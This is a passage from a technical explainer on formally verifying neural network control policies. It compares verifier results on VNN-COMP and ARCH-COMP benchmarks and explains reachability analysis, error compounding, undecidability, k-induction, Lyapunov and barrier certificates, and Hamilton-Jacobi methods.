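| ViT | classifies images | 3,072 | 62.5% | 41.5% |
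| MalBeWare | classifies malware | about 4,000 | 100% | 93% |
| MetaRoom | recognises objects indoors | 5,376 | 99% | 98% |
| TinyImageNet | classifies images | 9,408 | 87.5% | 51.5% |
| VGGNet16 | classifies images | up to 150,528 | 100% | 78% |

α,β-CROWN solved every query in the benchmarks with 30 inputs or fewer. Above that, its share does not fall steadily as inputs are added. It did better on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100, which has a third as many inputs, and it solved all 18 queries on VGGNet16.

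The size of the allowed change partly explains this. In MetaRoom, every pixel may vary, but only by as much as moving the camera roughly a hundredth of a millimetre or turning it a tiny fraction of a degree would cause. Some VGGNet16 queries allow only one pixel to change.

A count of inputs can also overstate how many of them vary. Kaulen and colleagues list 400 to 800 effective inputs for Collins RUL, a benchmark for predicting how long an aircraft part will last, but its robustness queries vary only 2 to 16 of them. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 Collins RUL queries. α,β-CROWN took about seven seconds on each, close to its time on ACAS Xu.

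Training affects verification because a network's weights determine how loose its bounds become. Some methods include bounds in the quantity that training minimises, which favours weights that are easier to verify. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained this way, using bounds from CROWN. This probably helps explain why they can be verified despite having 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The CORA benchmark trains one network design, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, in three ways, two of them meant to make verification easier.

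The way a network represents a function can matter even when the function stays the same. ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more unstable ReLUs. The principle is easy to see from the identity

z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z),

which replaces one linear value with two ReLUs that both switch when z passes c. Neither the inputs, their bounds nor the outputs change, yet the proof becomes harder. The ReluSplitter benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, including some from ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN solved 78 per cent of its queries and nnenum solved 11 per cent, although both had solved all of the standard ACAS Xu set. The benchmark also contains image classifiers, so the rewriting is not the only reason for the drop.

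The percentages are an imperfect comparison of difficulty, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its queries. The α,β-CROWN team proposed CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, and removed images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, so the results on these three cover only the harder cases. Time limits also differ between benchmarks, such as 20 seconds per query for safeNLP and 100 seconds for CIFAR-100.

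Difficulty also varies within a benchmark. Every CIFAR-100 query has 3,072 inputs, but α,β-CROWN solved some in under eight seconds, took almost a minute on others, and left about a third unsolved.

A verifier can also solve a larger share of queries because its guarantee is weaker. The verifier NNV declared 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries safe, far more than any other tool, but 19 of those answers counted as wrong under the table's scoring. NNV's developers say that one of its methods scales to larger inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The errors suggest that NNV used this method on CIFAR-100, since a sound verifier would not have made them.

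### What a proof with thousands of inputs covers

A proof over thousands of inputs nearly always covers only a small neighbourhood of one example. In the ViT benchmark, each colour value may change by up to 1/255 of its full range in either direction. The proof therefore covers at most 2/255 of the range of each of the 3,072 inputs, or about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of all possible images.

That fraction exaggerates the gap because nearly all possible images are random noise that no camera would record. MetaRoom gives a more realistic measure. If one proof covers camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre either way, covering one metre of travel takes 50,000 proofs. Those proofs would not cover movement in other directions, other camera angles or any change in the room.

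A local proof mainly protects against errors in the policy's observations. Marzari and colleagues describe the set X as typically a neighbourhood of one nominal state, wide enough to allow for sensor noise. In their example of a robot facing an obstacle, a proof shows that no sensor error within the stated limit can make the policy choose "forward", but the robot's next position needs a new proof.

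Many local proofs also check only that the policy chooses the same action as at the nominal state. If that action was already a mistake, such a proof shows that the policy makes the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood.

With few inputs, one query can cover much or all of the state space. ACAS Xu properties cover broad ranges of distances, angles and speeds, though not every possible encounter. Cersyve's properties must hold at every state within the bounds, for control tasks with two to six state variables.

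The Cersyve networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but verifying them over the whole space is hard even at that size. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. NeuralSAT completed four of the six proofs, and PyRAT completed two. The MetaRoom networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs, but PyRAT proved 95 of 100 queries, each covering only a tiny movement of the camera.

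## What happens when the check must follow the policy over many steps?

To show that a policy keeps CartPole's pole upright for 500 steps, a verifier has to follow every possible run at once. It starts from the whole box of starting states and repeats a loop:

1. Compute a set that contains every action the policy can choose in the current set of states, using the same kinds of bounds as for a single decision.
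2. Apply the environment's dynamics to those states and actions.
3. Enclose the result in a shape that is simple enough to store, such as a box.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe states. If it does not, make it the current set and start again, until the loop reaches the horizon.

Most physical systems change continuously, while the policy reads the state once per control period and holds its action until the next reading. For these systems, step 2 has to enclose all solutions of a differential equation over the whole period, because the system could pass through an unsafe state between readings.

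Steps 1 and 3 usually add some states that the system can never reach. The next pass also computes where those states would lead, so the error compounds.

### How the error compounds

Error can build up even with a single state variable. Suppose the policy chooses the action u = −x/2 and the next state is x + u, so the true state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that keeps only these two ranges computes a next state between −1.5 and 1.5, because it allows x = 1 with u = 0.5, even though the policy chooses u = −0.5 when x = 1. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed range is about ±58.

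Another kind of error, the wrapping effect, gets worse as the number of variables grows. If the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the square. After another 45-degree turn, the true square is upright again, but the computed box is twice as wide.

In d dimensions, consider a linear map whose matrix has every entry equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, with all rows at right angles to one another. Such matrices exist for 2, 4, 12 and 16 dimensions, among others. The map preserves all lengths, so the true set never changes size. Each new coordinate is a sum of d terms, each of which can reach 1/√d if the old coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The sum can therefore reach

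d × 1/√d = √d,

and a verifier that draws a new box after every step makes it √d times wider along every axis each time.

| State variables | Growth in width per step | Growth after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 499 |
| 16 | 4 | 1,024 |

This is the worst case for a length-preserving linear map. A map that only swaps the axes causes no growth at all.

Shorter steps can make the box even wider. If a square makes one full turn in eight steps of 45 degrees, the box ends up 16 times too wide, but if it makes the same turn in 360 steps of one degree, the box ends up about 480 times too wide. A policy that acts more often can therefore be harder to verify over the same length of time.

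### Sets that turn with the dynamics

Zonotopes, which PyRAT and CORA also use for single decisions, remove the wrapping effect for linear maps. A zonotope of states has the form

c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + … + ξₚgₚ,

with midpoint c, directions g and noise terms ξ. A linear map A turns c into Ac and each g into Ag, and the result is exactly the new set. A box in 16 dimensions needs 16 directions, or 272 numbers with the midpoint, and it still needs 272 after a thousand linear steps.

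A neural network policy is nonlinear, so the zonotope's list of directions grows at each step. Each unstable ReLU adds an error term with a new direction, and curvature in the dynamics adds more. With 100 unstable ReLUs per step, a zonotope would gain 5,000 directions in 50 steps. Tools limit this growth by periodically merging small directions into a box, which reintroduces some of the wrapping effect.

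Zonotopes also have flat sides, but nonlinear dynamics can bend a set into a curved shape, like a banana. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can curve because they allow products of the ξ terms.

Taylor models also represent curvature. They express each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. Expressing the policy's action as a polynomial in the same starting values preserves the relationship between state and action. In the one-variable example, the state is x₀ and the action is −x₀/2, so their sum is exactly x₀/2.

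The cost is the number of terms. A polynomial of degree k in n variables has up to C(n + k, k) of them:

| State variables | Terms at degree 1 | Terms at degree 2 | Terms at degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 70 |
| 12 | 13 | 91 | 1,820 |
| 24 | 25 | 325 | 20,475 |

Each state variable needs its own polynomial, so a degree-4 model has about 22,000 coefficients for 12 variables and about 490,000 for 24. This count still grows much more slowly than the size of a grid, because at a fixed degree it rises roughly as a power of the number of variables, with an exponent that depends on the degree.

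A lower-degree polynomial takes less computation but leaves more of the dynamics to the interval, where overestimation can build up from step to step. JuliaReach, a tool that combines Taylor models with zonotopes, uses degree 1 in the state variables in all the competition settings its developers list. It makes up for the lost precision by splitting the starting set into smaller boxes.

### Training a policy that is easier to follow

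Much of the error comes from approximating the policy network. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, avoid this by training a policy that needs no approximation. They divide the state space into a grid of cells. An extra layer at the front of the network replaces the state with the limits of its cell, so the network gives the same output throughout the cell. That output is a list of coefficients for a linear rule:

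action = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ.

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can train this network. Tian and colleagues then extract one linear rule per cell and pass the rules to Flow*, an established tool that uses Taylor models to follow how a system's state changes. Flow* uses only the rules, so the network's size has almost no effect on verification time. On a task with three state variables, networks with three layers of 100 neurons and networks with four layers of 200 all took about 3.3 seconds.

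Tian and colleagues compared their tool, LinCon, with two others that approximate ordinary networks, Polar and Verisig 2.0. LinCon verified all 26 of their test cases, Polar verified 20 and Verisig 2.0 verified 9. Almost half the cases used ReLU networks, which Verisig 2.0 cannot handle. LinCon's largest speedup over Verisig 2.0 was 438 times, on that three-variable task with the largest network, where Verisig 2.0 took 24 minutes on one processor core. When Verisig 2.0 used 20 cores, the speedup was 58 times. The speedup over Polar ranged from 1.4 to 55 times.

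The hardest task was a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, which has 12 state variables and three actions. LinCon followed it for 15 steps in about 18 minutes. Polar and Verisig 2.0 completed only two steps in two hours. The claim of "up to 7 times deeper" verification is based on this comparison.

The quadrotor policy used a grid with only one cell, so this result does not show that the grid scales to 12 variables. A single linear rule with 39 coefficients controlled the quadrotor everywhere. The number of cells is the product of the number of divisions along each axis, so two divisions per axis would give 16 cells for CartPole, the number Tian and colleagues used, and 4,096 for the quadrotor. A linear rule earned enough reward on this task, but other tasks may need many more cells.

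The tools also verified different policies, because LinCon needs its own kind of policy, and the quadrotors took different routes to the goal under these policies. Someone who already has a trained network would have to train a replacement to use LinCon.

### What current tools can prove

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous systems runs a yearly competition for tools that verify neural network controllers in a closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The docking and navigation controllers learned through reinforcement learning and many of the others learned by imitating a conventional controller, but the verification problem is the same either way.

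The table covers CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach, which combines the bounds from α,β-CROWN with Taylor models from Flow*. It omits the fourth tool, immrax, which assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of once per period and so solves a slightly different problem. The times run from the fastest successful tool to the slowest. The 2025 times, for the same three tools, come from *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025).

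| Benchmark | State variables | Control inputs | Control steps | Tools that succeeded | Time in 2026 | Time in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 20 | all three | 0.6–4 s | 0.6–11 s |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft advisories) | 3, plus the last advisory | one of 9 advisories | 10 | all three | under 0.4 s | under 0.4 s |
| TORA (cart on a spring), ReLU controller | 4 | 1 | 20 | all three | 3–66 s | 3–232 s |
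| Unicycle | 4 | 2 | 50 | all three | 7–11 s | 8–16 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 | 30 | all three | 2–22 s | 2–21 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 | 30 | CORA, CROWN-Reach | 135–412 s | 129–423 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 2 | 20 | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | 67–825 s | 67–2,399 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 | 40 | none | – | – |
| CartPole | 4 | 1 | 500 | none on the full starting set | – | – |
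| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 1 | 50 | all three | 0.5–3 s | 0.6–3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 | 30 | all three | 3–7 s | 3–6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach | 33–3,466 s | 30–3,485 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 6 | 20 | all three, by finding a violation | 2–7 s | 3–6 s |

The same tools succeeded on the same rows in both years. The main change was that JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model code, which cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. A fifth tool, NNV, took part only in 2025.

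The competition tests systems with at most 12 state variables and controllers with at most about a thousand neurons. Even in this small range, the number of variables predicts the result poorly. CORA proved the 12-variable quadrotor safe in 33 seconds, while two of the benchmarks with four variables went unsolved.

The airplane is a special case because its controller is unsafe. A single bad run proves this, and a tool can follow one run closely however many variables there are.

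### Why four variables can be harder than twelve

CartPole is hard to verify largely because of its number of steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so a verifier must follow it for 500 steps, at least ten times as many as on any other benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency lets error build up. The requirement is also much stricter than keeping the pole upright, since after eight seconds the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. König and colleagues also had trouble with their own CartPole policies, one of which they could verify for only 27 steps, which is consistent with error building up over many steps.

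CORA did complete a CartPole proof, in just under four minutes, after the range of each starting value was cut to 40 per cent of its original width. The smaller box covers 2.6 per cent of the original starting set by volume. Covering the whole set would take three boxes along each of the four axes, or 81 in all, and about five hours if every box took as long as the middle one. A system with 12 uncertain starting values would need 531,441 boxes at three per axis.

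The width of the starting set also determines how much nonlinearity matters. Smooth dynamics are almost linear over a narrow enough range, and the error of a linear approximation shrinks roughly with the square of the width. The starting ranges are 0.01 wide in attitude control and 0.3 wide in the double pendulum. This probably explains why attitude control took seconds, despite its six variables and nonlinear dynamics, while the double pendulum took minutes.

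On the quadrotor, all three tools had the same dynamics, controller and starting set. Six of the 12 variables could start anywhere in a range 0.8 wide, and the other six started at zero. CORA proved safety in 33 seconds, apparently without splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach split it into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove safety only for ranges a hundred times narrower, which took ten seconds. Covering the full starting set this way would take 10¹² (100⁶) boxes and about 300,000 years. The number of uncertain variables affects a tool much more if it has to split the starting set than if its sets follow the dynamics closely.

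Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to its safety rule, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The dynamics are linear, but the rule limits the craft's speed to 0.2 plus a small multiple of its distance from the target. JuliaReach could prove the same rule once its developers halved the range of starting velocities, so the rule's nonlinearity cannot be the only cause.

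A simpler explanation may be that the craft can start very close to the speed limit. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the limit is 0.403 and the highest allowed starting speed is 0.396, so a verifier that overestimates the speed by 2 per cent will report a possible violation before the craft has moved. Halving the starting velocities lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198, which leaves room for a much larger overestimate.

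The navigation benchmark gives the cleanest comparison because its two versions differ only in how the controller was trained. In both, a robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. One controller was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other with a method that updates the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained controller and 412 seconds, about 180 times as long, to verify the standard one. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 25 boxes for the set-trained controller and 640 for the standard one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

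### A racing car with 41 laser beams

A policy that uses a camera or a laser scanner may have far more inputs than the system has state variables. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a small racing car that drives down a hallway and turns a corner. The car's state has four variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. The controller receives none of these directly, only distances from a lidar, a sensor that measures how far laser beams travel before hitting something. It sets only the steering angle.

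The real sensor has 1,081 beams. Ivanov and colleagues trained controllers that used 21, 41 or 61 beams. They used an earlier version of Verisig to check that the car stayed at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, or 70 steps. Only the car's starting position across the hallway was uncertain, within a 20-centimetre range.

Verisig still had to divide that range into slices of 0.5 centimetres for the easier controllers and 0.2 centimetres for the harder ones. With 21 beams, it verified seven of the 12 controllers, taking 1 to 2.5 hours per slice. With 41 beams, it handled one of two controllers, taking more than three hours per slice, though two of the 100 slices did not finish within a day. With 61 beams, it could not verify either controller.

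Checking the network took only about 10 per cent of the time, and the sensor model took most of the rest. The formula for a beam's length depends on which wall the beam hits, so when the car's position is uncertain, the verifier may have to follow several cases separately. Beams nearly parallel to a wall are also difficult, because a tiny change in the car's heading can greatly change the measured distance.

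Ivanov and colleagues measured an average of 2.2 cases with 41 beams, compared with between 1.2 and 2.8 with 21, so their results do not show the exponential growth in computation that they describe. That growth would occur in the worst case for a verifier that treated the wall each beam hits as independent of the others, but the geometry rules out most combinations. The beams fan out in order, so if one passes to the left of a corner, all the beams further left do too. Ten beams near a corner can therefore divide between the two walls in only 11 ways, instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

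The car's position and heading determine every distance measured by the beams, so extra beams add no new uncertainty. They make the proof need more computation because the verifier has to bound each distance separately, which discards the relations between them. A tool that kept those relations could in principle do much better.

The team also tested the controllers on the real car. With most reflective surfaces in the hallway covered, the 21-beam controllers completed about 90 per cent of their runs without hitting a wall. With the surfaces uncovered, one controller that Verisig had proved safe crashed in all ten runs. The proof assumed that every beam returns the true distance, and reflections break that assumption.

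### A system with a billion variables

At the other extreme, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, analysed how hot the centre of a heated block could get over 1,000 time steps. They divided the block into a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points, each with its own temperature, which gives a billion state variables.

Heat flow is linear, so the state at time t is

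x(t) = e^(At) x(0),

where the matrix A describes how each point exchanges heat with its neighbours. For a billion variables, the matrix e^(At) would have 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to compute or store. The problem needs almost none of them. The only unknown at the start is the temperature z of one heated region, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the only quantity of interest is the temperature at the centre. Since the system is linear, that temperature is

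y(t) = r(t) × z,

where r(t) is the centre's temperature when z = 1. One simulation gives r(t) for every time step, and multiplying it by 1.1 gives the highest temperature the centre can reach.

The simulation is still a large computation, but A is mostly zeros, with about seven non-zero entries per row. A is also symmetric, which allows a method that needs much less memory. Bak and colleagues give the running time as about 13 hours in one place and about 30 in another.

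The approach can also handle many uncertain starting values. In another test, Bak and colleagues combined 2.7 million copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, each with eight uncertain starting values, into one system with 76 million state variables. Checking a limit on the average of one variable across all the copies took 79 minutes. Because the limit applies to a single number, one simulation of a transposed version of the system shows how that number depends on all 22 million uncertain values. SpaceEx, an established tool that does not use this shortcut, reached only 560 variables.

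These results guarantee less than a sound proof would, because the method uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic with a small error tolerance and checks the system only at the chosen time steps.

Neither system contains a neural network, and adding one would remove the linearity that the method relies on. In a linear system, a 10 per cent hotter start makes the centre exactly 10 per cent hotter. If a ReLU policy controlled the heating, a small change in the starting temperature could switch some of its neurons on or off, so the result of one simulation would no longer determine the results of the others.

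## Can safety be proved for unlimited time?

The CartPole controller in the ARCH competition acts 50 times a second, so one day of operation takes 4.3 million steps. None of the tools could follow it for 500 steps from the full starting set. A proof for unlimited time therefore has to avoid following the policy step by step, and no method for doing so works on every system.

### A limit that starts at two variables

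A ReLU network is a piecewise affine map, which means its input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions and the map is linear plus a constant on each one. If the policy π is a ReLU network and the environment's rule T is also piecewise affine, then so is one step of the closed loop, from x to T(x, π(x)).

In 1994 Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved that reachability is undecidable for piecewise affine maps in two dimensions, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every such map, whether applying it repeatedly takes a given starting point to a given target. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine, 2023) reports that the one-dimensional problem is still open even for maps with two pieces, and gives an algorithm for two-piece maps that never send two points to the same place. For maps with a single piece, an algorithm that works in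 any number of dimensions has existed since the 1980s.

Two dimensions are enough because a two-dimensional map can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. One way is to write the symbols to the left of the machine's head as the digits of one number and those to the right as the digits of another. An extra leading digit records the machine's internal state. Moving the head takes a digit off the front of one number and adds one to the front of the other. Taking the 4 off 0.472, for example, gives 10 × 0.472 − 4 = 0.72. The leading digits determine which rule applies, so the map needs only finitely many pieces. The machine halts when the two numbers enter a certain region, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

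A ReLU policy can compute a map of this kind. If the encoding uses only odd digits, there are gaps between numbers with different leading digits, and a continuous function can join the rules across those gaps. ReLU networks can represent any continuous piecewise affine function exactly. If the environment's next state is the policy's action and the halting region is unsafe, a verifier that was sound and complete for unlimited time would solve the halting problem. No such verifier exists, even for two state variables.

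The limit applies to proving safety more than to finding failures. If a policy starts from one known state and eventually fails, a long enough simulation will show the failure. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) describes the problem of reaching a region as undecidable but recursively enumerable, meaning that an algorithm can eventually confirm that a system reaches the region whenever it does. No algorithm can confirm safety in every case where the system is safe.

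Safety is still easy to prove for many individual systems. In the earlier example where the state halves at every step, the range from −1 to 1 maps into itself, so a state that starts there stays there forever.

A system's structure can also matter more than its dimension. Varonka and Watanabe (2025), in *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*, studied the piecewise affine updates that value iteration, a planning method, uses to compute the best achievable probabilities in a Markov decision process. Under a standard assumption, the updated values converge to a single fixed point and never move further from it. Once they are closer to the fixed point than a given target is, they can no longer reach that target. Whether they ever reach it is therefore decidable in any dimension, provided the target is not the fixed point itself. Several methods below also rely on a quantity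 that can only change in one direction.

### Induction

A set of states is an inductive invariant if it meets three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- One step from any state in the set leads to another state in the set.

A policy that starts inside such a set never leaves it. The third condition involves only one step, but it has to hold for every state in the set.

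The set of all safe states, the obvious candidate, often fails because of states that the system never visits. Suppose a safe state c leads to a failure, only state b leads to c, and nothing leads to b. The system can reach c only if it starts at b or c, but the set still fails because it contains c, which has an unsafe successor.

A method called k-induction handles such cases by checking longer sequences of states. It checks that the first k states of every run are safe, and that no sequence of k safe states, starting anywhere, leads to an unsafe one. In the example, the proof fails for k = 1 because of c, and for k = 2 because of b followed by c. It succeeds for k = 3 because no state comes before b. If b could also lead back to itself, the proof would fail for every k.

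*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applied k-induction to policies that manage computer networks. The paper's tool, whiRL 2.0, translates each property into queries for the neural network verifier Marabou. One policy, Aurora, decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Aurora's 30 inputs are three statistics for each of its last ten decisions, and it has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs.

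Amir and colleagues proved that if network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. A "good" state is one in which it does so, and the query asks whether there are states

x₁, x₂, …, x_k

that can follow one another under excellent conditions without any of them being good. If there are none, Aurora raises its rate at least once in every k decisions, forever. The proof succeeded at k = 2 within a few seconds. The opposite property, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor, needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

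Each step needs its own copy of the network, so at k = 5 the query contains 240 ReLUs and 150 inputs. But consecutive states share nine of their ten past decisions, so only 42 of the inputs are distinct. That is still far more than the 12 state variables of the largest ARCH benchmarks, and the proof covers unlimited time. The proof was possible because the network is small and the environment has almost no dynamics to model, since any new statistics within the stated range can follow the old ones.

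The tool's other two case studies needed only one decision at a time. Pensieve chooses the resolution for the next few seconds of a video and has 25 inputs. whiRL 2.0 proved in about 20 minutes that Pensieve does not favour the highest resolution when downloads are slow. The property sets all eight past download times to the same value, chosen from 111 values between 4 and 15 seconds. This appears to leave only one input free in each query, the number of video chunks still to download.

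DeepRM is a policy that assigns computing jobs to processors and memory. whiRL 2.0 proved within seconds that the policy has a fault. When the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even if no processor or memory is free.

Such proofs also depend on encoding the property correctly. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) got a different result from whiRL for an Aurora property and traced the difference to an encoding error in whiRL, which whiRL's developers confirmed.

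### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A certificate gives every state a number, and a proof that this number can only move in one direction replaces the search through sequences. The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function, which engineers use to show that a system settles at a chosen resting state x*. For a system that changes continuously at rate f(x) under its policy, a Lyapunov function V satisfies

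V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every other state x.

The last inequality means that V falls along every path, so if V starts at or below some level c, it never rises above c. If the states with V ≤ c all lie inside the region where the inequalities hold, and none of them is unsafe, the policy is safe forever starting from any of them.

A barrier function B proves safety without requiring the system to settle. In a common version for systems that move in steps, it satisfies

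- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- B(T(x, π(x))) ≤ B(x) at every safe state.

B starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state, where B is positive. For example, suppose a system halves its state at every step, starts between −1 and 1, and is unsafe outside that range. Then B(x) = x² − 1 works.

Someone still has to find the function. Researchers now often train it as a neural network, together with the policy, and then verify the inequalities. The horizon no longer affects the amount of computation, but the inequalities must hold at every state in a region with as many dimensions as the system has state variables.

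The simplest way to check an inequality over a region is to cut the region into cells and test the centre of each one. Suppose the inequality holds with a margin of at least m everywhere, and the quantity being tested changes by at most K per unit of distance. In d dimensions, the corner of a cell with side s is s√d/2 from its centre, so the test covers the whole cell if Ks√d/2 ≤ m. For a region from −1 to 1 along each axis, this takes about

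(K√d / m)ᵈ

cells. If the verifier also computes the slope at each centre, and knows that the curvature is at most H, the error shrinks with the square of the cell's width. The number of cells is then about (Hd/m)^(d/2). The table uses K = H = 1 and a margin of 0.1, rounds up to whole cells along each axis, and assumes a microsecond per cell.

| State variables | Cells without slopes | Time | Cells with slopes | Time |
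|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 0.2 ms | 25 | 0.03 ms |
| 6 | 244 million | 4 minutes | 262,144 | 0.3 s |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 107,000 years | 3.1 × 10¹² | 36 days |

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) proves worst-case bounds with the same exponents, d and d/2. Its networks have slopes that cannot exceed a chosen limit, which also makes it possible to bound their curvature. The verifier splits only the cells it cannot yet settle, so it usually needs far fewer cells than the worst case.

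A policy and a Lyapunov function were trained together for each of six systems. The slowest part of verification was checking that the function decreases. The table gives the average times for five of the systems, measured with two-layer networks on one graphics card.

| System | State variables | Time to check the decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s |
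| CartPole | 4 | 13 s |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 8 minutes |
| Factory robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

Going from four variables to six multiplied the time by about 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by about 68. If every two variables added after that also multiplied the time by 68, 12 variables would take about five years. This is a rough extrapolation, because the systems differ in more than their number of variables. The Cersyve certificates that Kaulen and colleagues included in VNN-COMP 2025 cover systems with at most six variables.

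Certificates and step-by-step methods therefore suit different systems. Wei and colleagues proved their CartPole policy stable for unlimited time in seconds, whereas the ARCH tools failed on a different CartPole policy. The comparison is not quite fair, because Wei and colleagues trained their policy to be verifiable, while the ARCH tools were run on a policy supplied to them. The step-by-step method works better on the 12-variable quadrotor. CORA needed only 33 seconds because it had to cover only the states that the policy could reach from a small starting set.

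The CartPole check took 78 seconds when the Lyapunov function had four layers instead of two. Halving the slope limit cut the time for the robot arm check to about five hours.

Two established tools did much worse in the same tests. dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic, did not finish the CartPole decrease check in four hours, and α,β-CROWN hit errors on every system except the pendulum. Those errors may reflect how α,β-CROWN was set up. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extended the tool to handle the derivatives in Lyapunov conditions and found it 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. This figure covers only the systems they could formally verify, which implies that they could not verify some others.

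### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the states inside its proven level set. For the pendulum, that set filled 72 to 75 per cent of the state space in Wei and colleagues' tests, compared with 23 per cent for a standard linear controller. For the CartPole policy that Li and colleagues trained, it filled less than 1 per cent of the box used in training. Li and colleagues expect the share to shrink further in higher dimensions. For example, a safe region that spans half of each axis fills 6 per cent of a four-dimensional box but 0.02 per cent of a 12-dimensional one.

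The small share also makes training harder, because random samples nearly always land outside the safe region. Li and colleagues therefore choose half of their training states from inside the current estimate of the region and half from near or beyond its edge. They expand the training box as successful runs move further out. In a second stage, they search for states that violate the Lyapunov condition and retrain on them until the search finds none. They then try to prove the condition.

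Both teams also exclude a small area around the resting state, where V is almost flat and tiny errors can break the inequality. Wei and colleagues allow for disturbances such as friction and gusts, so they guarantee that the system ends up near the resting state and stays there. Their verifier also accepts violations smaller than a set tolerance, which is harmless for the decrease condition as long as the required rate of decrease is larger than the tolerance.

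### Random environments

If the environment is random, V may rise on some steps even under a good policy. A supermartingale certificate only requires that it does not rise on average:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state,
- V(x) ≥ L at every unsafe state,
- the average of V after one step from any safe state x is at most V(x).

By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1/L. For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1, and at each step doubles with probability 1/3 or halves with probability 2/3. Its expected value after one step equals its current value, so V(x) = x is a supermartingale. The probability that the quantity ever reaches 1,024 is therefore at most 1/1,024, and in this case the bound is exact.

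The verifier again has to check every state in the region and, for each cell, bound an average over the random disturbances. If there are two random variables, each divided into ten parts, this bound takes 100 evaluations per cell.

A random system cannot be safe for unlimited time if every step has at least some fixed chance of failure, however small. Failure is then eventually certain, and no certificate with L above 1 exists. A weaker certificate lets its average value rise by up to c per step, which gives a failure probability of at most (1 + cn)/L over n steps. With c = 0.01 and L = 10,000, the bound is 0.11 per cent for a thousand steps, but for a million steps it exceeds 1 and gives no information.

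### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a safety value for every state instead of guessing a function and checking it. Let h(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, counted as negative inside the unsafe set. For a fixed policy, the value is the smallest margin that the system will ever have:

V(x) = min( h(x), V(T(x, π(x))) ).

A solver starts with V = h and applies this equation repeatedly until V stops changing. The policy is safe forever from any state where the final V is positive.

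The usual version finds every state from which some policy could stay safe, instead of checking one fixed policy. It assumes the best available action against the worst disturbance at each state. For systems that change continuously, the equation becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

Solvers normally store V on a grid. With 100 points per axis and 8 bytes per point, the grid takes 0.8 gigabytes for four state variables, 8 terabytes for six, and 8 × 10²⁴ bytes for 12. One way to reduce the memory needed is to split the system into smaller subsystems and solve each separately. The grid values are numerical approximations, so they prove safety only if the solver bounds its error between grid points.

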